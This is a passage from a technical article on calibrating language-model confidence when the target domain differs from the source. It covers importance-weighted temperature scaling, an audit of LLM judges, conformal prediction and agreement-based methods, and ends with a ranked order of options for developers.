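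How much this matters depends on the degree of overlap. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, describe overlap with an exponent γ. Within radius r of a target input, the target's share of examples may exceed the source's by a factor that grows like 1/r^γ as r shrinks. If the weights have an upper limit, γ is 0, and target labels help only if they far outnumber source labels. If part of the target lies outside the source, γ is infinite and source labels are of little use. Between these extremes, the source becomes sparse in places where the target doesn't, and target labels are more valuable when γ is larger.

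Kpotufe and Martinet prove lower bounds on classification error that hold even for a learner with unlimited unlabeled data from both domains. Their rates don't apply directly to temperature scaling, because training the flexible classifiers they study takes many more labels than fitting one temperature. But temperature scaling faces the same underlying problem, since unlabeled texts can't show how often the model is right where the source has few examples.

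Collecting more unlabeled target texts also can't establish whether weighting is appropriate. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues) constructs tasks that look identical in the available data, but reweighting greatly improves the result in one and severely worsens it in another.

### A learning curve for the temperature

Experiments offer little guidance on the right number of target texts. Park and colleagues never vary the number of unlabeled target images, and Afrin and Shihab use 16 unlabeled target questions in every transfer. A developer can instead measure how quickly the temperature settles on the data at hand:

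1. Keep the labeled source examples and the representation fixed.
2. Draw random subsets of the target texts, doubling the size each time, for example 50, 100, 200 and 400.
3. For each subset, choose the penalty, train the domain classifier with cross-fitting, compute the weights and fit T.
4. Repeat with about 20 random orders of the target texts.
5. Plot T, the held-out AUROC and the ESS against the number of target texts, and add the bootstrap interval for T from the full set.
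6. Stop collecting texts when further doublings leave T well within that interval and the AUROC has leveled off.

The spread between the random orders understates the uncertainty near the right end of the plot. Two subsets that each contain 90% of the target texts share most of their texts, so they give nearly the same temperature even if the full set is much too small. A fairer test splits the target texts into two disjoint halves and fits a temperature with each. If the temperature's variance is inversely proportional to the number of target texts, the uncertainty that remains with the full set is roughly half the typical difference between the two estimates.

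A stable temperature can also be wrong, because the strong penalty that suits a small target set can keep T close to the unweighted source temperature while the set doubles in size several times. If the AUROC is still rising over those doublings, the classifier is still learning to tell the domains apart, and T may start to move later.

The bootstrap can show which dataset contributes more error. The developer runs it once resampling only the target texts and once resampling only the labeled source examples, retraining the domain classifier each time. In the easy/hard example with 50 target texts and 1,000 labeled source examples, the target texts contribute a standard error of 1.7 percentage points to the estimated accuracy and the source examples contribute 2.8. Doubling the target texts would lower the combined error from 3.3 points to 3.0, while doubling the labeled source examples would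 lower it to 2.6. If the curve for T is flat but the ESS remains very low, the developer needs labeled source examples that look more like the target, or labels for the target texts.

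## Tests on language models and comparison with a few target labels

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of importance-weighted temperature scaling on embeddings from current language models. The most direct evidence comes from the September 2026 audit by Afrin and Shihab, who applied importance weights to Platt scaling rather than temperature scaling. They also compared corrections fitted on source labels with corrections fitted on a few target labels.

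### The audit of language-model judges

The audited models act as judges. Each receives a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how correct that answer is. The results may not apply to a model's confidence in its own answers, for which it has no reference answer.

The eight domains, with 40 questions each, cover mathematics, exam questions, reading comprehension, two kinds of yes/no question, summaries, programming and common misconceptions. Each judge gives 8 × 7 = 56 transfers from one domain to another. Eight small open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters account for 448 transfers, four open models with 7 to 9 billion for 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 56. The eight small judges also graded a second set of answers, written by a different model, which adds 448 more transfers, for a total of 1,176. These transfers are far from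 independent, because they share 13 judges and eight domains.

Afrin and Shihab split each domain's questions into sets of 24 and 16. For each transfer, they fitted the correction on the source's 24 labeled questions and tested it on the target's 24. They used the target's other 16 questions without labels to estimate the weights, and with labels to fit competing corrections. The domain classifier was a logistic regression on word and phrase counts, and they clipped the weights at their 95th percentile.

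The table gives the average Brier score on the target for the main 448 transfers, calculated from the reported changes. "Made worse" is the share of transfers in which the correction raised the Brier score. The last column gives the change for the second set of answers.

| Correction | Brier score | Change | Made worse | Change, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | – | – | – |
| Source temperature | 0.267 | −0.147 | 13% | −0.143 |
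| Temperature from the seven other domains pooled | 0.251 | −0.163 | 17% | −0.152 |
| Source Platt scaling | 0.362 | −0.052 | 34% | −0.058 |
| Weighted source Platt scaling | 0.362 | −0.052 | 34% | −0.067 |
| Label-shift correction (EM) | 0.437 | +0.023 | 49% | +0.043 |
| Temperature from 16 target labels | 0.243 | −0.171 | 9% | −0.155 |
| Platt scaling from 16 target labels | 0.278 | −0.136 | 12% | −0.102 |

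Weighting changed nothing on the main set and gave a slight improvement on the second, but that improvement was well within the uncertainty. The choice between Platt and temperature scaling mattered much more. In 20% of the source fits, the slope of Platt scaling fell almost to zero, so every answer got nearly the same confidence, close to the source accuracy. That confidence is badly wrong in a target with a different accuracy. Temperature scaling has no intercept, so it can't carry over the source accuracy in this way.

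The audit should also have included a baseline that always states a confidence of 0.5, which gives a Brier score of exactly 0.25 whatever the accuracy. Only the temperature estimated from 16 target labels beat this baseline on average, by just 0.007. Much of the benefit of temperature scaling here therefore came from pulling overconfident scores towards 0.5. The small judges' scores only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.61, so temperature scaling could do little else to improve the Brier score.

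The larger judges started from better scores, but correction with source labels worked less well for them. For the four with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the uncorrected Brier score was 0.299. Source Platt scaling raised it by 0.018 on average and made 55% of transfers worse, while Platt scaling on 16 target labels lowered it by 0.118. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the uncorrected score was 0.232. Source Platt scaling raised it by 0.052, and target Platt scaling lowered it by 0.052 without making any transfer worse. This is a single commercial model, so the trend is only suggestive.

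### Constructed tests of the weights

A programming error could make a correction change nothing, so Afrin and Shihab used the judges' real scores to build artificial shifts for which they knew the right weights. In one shift, weighting had to help. They set the probability that an answer is right to 0.75 for scores below the median and 0.25 for scores above it, then made high scores common in the source and low scores common in the target.

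Afrin and Shihab didn't allow Platt scaling to reverse the order of the scores, so its best fit here gives every answer the same confidence. Without weights, that confidence is low because most source answers are wrong, although most target answers are right. With weights, the low-scoring source answers count more, and the fitted confidence rises. The table gives the average Brier score on the target for this shift and three others.

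| Artificial shift | Unweighted | Estimated correction | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed so that weighting must help | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Accuracy at each score reversed | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

The label-shift row uses EM for its estimated correction, and the other rows use importance weights. In the first row, the estimated weights improved the result as much as the true weights did, so the weighted fit works. The weighted result is still slightly worse than the score of 0.25 from always predicting 0.5.

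The first test would be less informative for temperature scaling. If the median score were 0.5, answers scored above 0.5 would usually be wrong and answers scored below it usually right. Fitting would then push the temperature as high as possible, with or without weights.

These tests also don't show that the weights work on text. The artificial shift is in a single number, the judge's score, and each source sample has 200 examples. In the real transfers, the classifier had to learn from 40 questions, which contained many more words and phrases than there were questions.

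### Does the audit show missing overlap?

Across the real transfers, the median AUROC was 1.0 and the median ESS was 23.9 out of 24. Afrin and Shihab conclude that source and target have almost no overlap in word counts, but make no claim about other representations. An AUROC from 40 training texts is already doubtful because of Cover's theorem, and they don't state in the main text or the appendices whether they computed it on held-out questions.

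The same settings can produce both figures without any shift, as an extreme case shows. Suppose no two of the 40 questions share a word, and each question's word counts are scaled to length 1, as is usual. With the penalty that Afrin and Shihab used, logistic regression then gives every source question a 0.32 probability of coming from the target and every target question a 0.52 probability. The AUROC on these questions is 1.0, but because the source questions all have the same probability, their weights are equal and the ESS is 24 out of 24.

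This calculation doesn't depend on where the questions came from, so all 40 could be from the same dataset. For new questions that share no words with the first 40, the classifier would give both sets the same probability, and the AUROC would be 0.5. Real questions share some common words, which would make the weights slightly uneven.

With their existing data, Afrin and Shihab could train the same classifier to separate the 24 questions from the 16 within one domain, where there is no shift. If the AUROC is again close to 1.0 and the ESS close to 24, neither figure is evidence of missing overlap.

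Some pairs of domains may well lack overlap, but it is less clear that the two sets of yes/no questions do. The audit shows that weights from 40 short texts do not correct usefully. It leaves open whether weights from several thousand texts, or from features that predict errors, would do better.

The ESS didn't help predict the results either. In a regression on the Brier score after correction, the coefficient of the log ESS was 0.22, with a 95% interval from −4.8 to 9.6. We would expect such a wide interval if the ESS hardly varies between transfers.

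### How rough a temperature from 16 labels is

A temperature fitted on only 16 target labels can vary widely from sample to sample. In the easy/hard example, where every answer has a confidence of 0.9 and the target accuracy is 0.66, the accuracy measured on 16 target answers has a standard error of 0.12. A measured accuracy one standard error above the true value gives a temperature of 1.7, and one standard error below gives 13. In about 14% of such samples, half or fewer of the answers are right, and the fitted temperature is the highest allowed.

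This wide range of temperatures has little effect on the target log loss, because confidence changes little at high temperatures. A temperature of 1.7 gives a confidence of 0.78 and a loss of 0.68, while a temperature of 13 gives a confidence of 0.54 and a loss of 0.67. Both losses are above the lowest possible loss of 0.64, but below the 0.74 with the source temperature and the 0.85 without correction.

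The audit's results are similar. Afrin and Shihab repeated the main analysis with ten different splits of the questions. The temperature from 16 target labels lowered the Brier score by 0.152 to 0.186, compared with 0.125 to 0.168 for the source temperature. In every split, the temperature from target labels was the best or tied for the best, and it did harm in at most 16% of transfers. Target labels therefore give a consistent but small advantage when the developer fits only a temperature.

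A developer could use the target labels to test a correction fitted on the source, rather than to fit a temperature. Afrin and Shihab derive a test that rejects a correction if the labels indicate that its calibration error exceeds a chosen limit, with a 95% guarantee against false rejections. But with 16 labels per domain, it rejected no corrections in 2,688 cases. In simulations with 1,024 labels, it detected only 13% of the corrections whose calibration error exceeded 0.10.

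The difference in accuracy between source and target does not reliably predict how source Platt scaling will change the Brier score either. Its correlation with that change was 0.25 on the main set, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and 0.09 on the second set. The uncorrected Brier score on the 16 labeled target questions was a better predictor of the Brier score after correction on both sets.

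Corrections can also improve the Brier score but still lead to worse decisions. Afrin and Shihab considered a system that accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.5 and incurs a fixed penalty for each one it rejects. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains pushed many scores below 0.5, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37% and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728. Temperature scaling would have left these decisions unchanged, since it never moves a score across 0.5.

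*Baszta* (2026) presents a classifier for harmful Polish text and reports another case where corrections fitted on source data transferred poorly. It measures performance with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On text from a new domain, Platt scaling and isotonic regression fitted on source data raised the average F1 over categories only from 0.18 to 0.22. Separate decision thresholds for each category gave 0.60, but these were chosen on the labeled test set itself. F1 measures decisions, not calibration, so this is only indirect evidence about temperatures.

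### The exchange rate between source and target labels

As a rule of thumb, weighted source examples estimate target accuracy at most about as precisely as a number of target labels equal to their ESS. The variance of a weighted accuracy is roughly σ²/ESS, where σ² is the variance of a single outcome, and the variance with m target labels is σ²/m. In the easy/hard example, 1,000 source examples with exact weights have an ESS of 308, so they are about as precise as 308 target labels.

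The rule assumes that the weights are right and that covariate shift holds. If the weighted accuracy has a bias β that more data wouldn't remove, its mean squared error is β² + σ²/ESS. The number of target labels that gives the same error is

m = σ² / (β² + σ²/ESS).

The table applies this formula to the easy/hard example, where σ² = 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.224.

| Labeled source examples | ESS | Worth in target labels, no bias | Bias of 5 points | Bias of 10 points |
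|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31 | 31 | 23 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 308 | 308 | 70 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 3,077 | 3,077 | 87 | 22 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 90 | 22 |

If the model is on average 10 percentage points less accurate on target texts than on source texts with the same features, no amount of source data is more useful than 22 target labels. Without weights, the bias in this example is 18 points, and about seven target labels are as useful as any amount of source data. The developer can't determine the bias from the unlabeled data, so the ESS is only an upper limit on the number of target labels the source data can replace.

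The limit can be far too high if the weights have failed. In the audit, the ESS was 23.9, which would imply that the weighted source examples were worth more than 16 target labels. But weighted Platt scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.052, compared with 0.136 for Platt scaling fitted on 16 target labels. The rule is only meaningful for weights that have passed the checks on the held-out AUROC and on the weighted features. Even then it is approximate, because the ESS formula ignores the loss.

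A developer who trusts the weights can also combine source and target labels, for example by rescaling the source weights to sum to their ESS, giving each target example a weight of 1, and fitting T on both sets together. In the easy/hard example, 100 source examples and 16 target labels give a standard error of about 7 percentage points for the target accuracy, compared with 12 for the target labels alone and 9 for the source examples alone.

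### An early negative result on text

Researchers in language processing tried importance weighting well before current language models. In *Importance weighting and unsupervised domain adaptation of POS taggers*, Plank, Johannsen and Søgaard (2014) applied it to programs that label each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. The source was text from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the targets were web answers, reviews, emails, weblogs and newsgroups.

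A logistic regression was trained to separate source sentences from target sentences and used to score each source sentence by five-fold cross-validation. The tagger was then retrained with the resulting weights. Three representations were tried, based on words, word clusters and dictionary categories. None improved accuracy significantly on any target, even after the weights were rescaled or grouped into bins.

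Plank and colleagues attribute this result to a lack of overlap. In the source's test set, 11.5% of words did not occur in the training data, compared with 22% to 30% in the targets. Weighting the source data gives no information about how to label words that are missing from it. When they instead used a dictionary to limit the possible labels of unseen words, accuracy rose significantly on all five targets, for example from 94.8% to 96.0% on weblogs. Most words that did occur in the source had the same label everywhere, which left little for weights to correct.

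They also tried 500 random sets of weights from each of three distributions, and none helped significantly. This is weak evidence against weighting, because random weights are unrelated to a sentence's content and so, over thousands of sentences, leave the mix of sentence types almost unchanged.

The experiment retrains a model with many parameters, so its result may not carry over to temperature scaling. However, temperature scaling has the same problem with text that is missing from the source data.

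### Reweighted conformal prediction

Most recent work that applies domain-classifier weights to language models concerns conformal prediction, which returns a list of answers instead of a confidence score. The standard method chooses a probability threshold so that the list contains the right answer for about 90% of the labeled source questions. The weighted method chooses it so that the questions whose lists contain the right answer make up 90% of the total weight.

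Lin, Li and colleagues, whose tests on MMLU exam questions cover 272 pairs of subjects, add a precaution. They act as if there were one more source question, with a weight of λ, that no list could get right. The share of the total weight on this imaginary question is

π = λ / (Σwᵢ + λ).

With λ set to the largest weight in the source, π provably lies between 1/(ESS + 1) and 1/(√ESS + 1). The lists therefore grow when a few examples carry most of the weight. When the ESS is below 9, π exceeds 10%, and only a list of all six answer options reaches the 90% target.

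Weighted lists contained the right answer more often than unweighted ones, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of longer lists. With a smaller λ, the lists were shorter and could miss the 90% target for subjects that differed strongly. The researchers argue that the method does more than lengthen every list, because it helped most where the unweighted lists fell furthest short. But longer lists alone could produce some of this pattern, since those cases have more missing answers to recover. A comparison with unweighted lists of the same length would help settle the question.

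Temperature scaling has no equivalent of this precaution, so the success of weighted lists is limited evidence that weighted temperatures would work. Lin, Li and colleagues mention combining their method with temperature scaling as future work.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests weights computed from embeddings more directly, by applying weighted conformal prediction to four classifiers that detect harmful text. For three of them (Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma), logistic regression separated source and target embeddings perfectly, so every weight fell to the lowest value allowed. The ESS was about 300 because the weights were all equal. Weighting recovered much of the lost coverage (the share of cases in which the returned set contains the right label) only for the fourth classifier, DeBERTa.

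| Shift, DeBERTa | ESS | Gain in coverage, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased text | 46 | 39 |
| Text from a later period | 88 | 16 |
| Text with an adversarial ending | 206 | 2 |

The gain was largest where the ESS was lowest, which fits the earlier result that weights can't make a large correction without reducing the ESS. But the experiment doesn't isolate covariate shift, because all the source texts had one label and all the shifted texts had the other. Each test had only 200 shifted texts, so some of the perfect separation may again be due to chance.

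The same weaknesses appear in theory and in image experiments. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, attribute the failures of weighted lists to overfitted weights and the high variance of the threshold. They clip the weights while estimating them and prove that this bounds the expected shortfall in coverage. They can also estimate from the data how much to raise the coverage target to compensate. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that density ratios were hard to learn from images but easier to learn from the model's scores for the possible labels.

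### Confidence from agreement between answers

Unlabeled target questions can do more than train a domain classifier. The developer can also have the model answer them several times. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, use agreement between two answers as a substitute for correctness. Their simplest version has four steps:

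1. Sample two answers to each unlabeled question.
2. Record 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't.
3. Fit a non-decreasing step function that predicts agreement from the average token probability of the first answer.
4. In use, generate one answer and let the step function convert its token probability into a confidence.

A single pair of answers gives little information about one question, but the average over many questions shows how often answers with a given score are repeated. Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on two mathematics and three question-answering datasets, in 36 combinations. The average ECE fell from 0.197 with raw token probabilities to 0.069, compared with 0.051 for a method trained on correctness labels. ECE fell more on question answering, from 0.293 to 0.094, but ended lower on mathematics, at 0.045. The step function did significantly better than a temperature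 fitted to the same agreement data.

The developer should fit the step function on questions from the target. Fitting it on one mathematics dataset and using it on the other gives an ECE of 0.140, worse than the 0.101 for raw token probabilities. Since the method needs no labels, there is usually no reason to fit it on a different dataset.

Its main weakness is that a model can agree with itself and be wrong. Suppose each question has one right answer and the model's two answers are independent samples. A model that is right 60% of the time could agree with itself in anything from 36% to 100% of pairs. Agreement is 36% (0.6²) if the model has a 60% chance of being right on every question and never repeats a wrong answer, and 100% if it always gives the same answer to the same question. Accuracy can therefore never exceed the square root of the agreement rate, so an agreement rate of 49% limits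 accuracy to 70%. But high agreement doesn't rule out low accuracy, so a model that repeats the same wrong answers with high confidence will stay overconfident.

Other label-free methods use the base model (the language model before it was trained to follow instructions), which is often better calibrated. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) correct a model where its confidence contradicts that of a calibrated reference. For example, a model might give an event a probability of 10% in half of all cases and 70% in the other half, for an average of 40%. If a calibrated reference always gives 50%, the event happens half the time, so the model's average is too low. With base models as the reference, the method reduced the ECE of three families of 8-billion-parameter models by over 40% on common benchmarks.

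*BaseCal* (2026) also takes its confidence from the base model. On trivia and exam questions, it reports results comparable to those of temperature scaling with labels. Both methods depend on the base model being well calibrated on the target, which the developer can't check without labels. Zollo and colleagues found that confidence from base models was poorly calibrated in their tests of reasoning models.

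### Which options to try first

The evidence suggests the following order.

1. Grade a random sample of target answers, with the same rule that will define success in use. With 100 or more, fit the temperature on them and stop. In the easy/hard example, 100 labels give the target accuracy a standard error of 4.7 percentage points.
2. With 16 to 100 labels, still fit a temperature on them, but set limits such as 1 and 10 so that a few lucky or unlucky answers can't produce an extreme value. Platt scaling has a second parameter to estimate and did worse than temperature scaling with 16 labels in the main audit.
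3. Without target labels, pool labeled examples from as many related datasets as possible and fit one temperature. This came close to the temperature from 16 target labels in the audit, though it did harm almost twice as often.
4. If the task has answers that a program can compare, sample two answers to each target question and calibrate on their agreement.
5. Apply importance weights to the pooled examples, using features that predict the model's errors. Keep the weighted temperature only if the held-out AUROC is well below 1, the ESS is at least about 100, and the weighted features match those of the target.
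6. Compare the average confidence on the target under each label-free method. If they differ by 15 or 20 points, grade about 50 target answers to decide between them. This gives a standard error of about 7 points.
7. If grading is impossible and the methods disagree, don't use the confidence to accept answers automatically.
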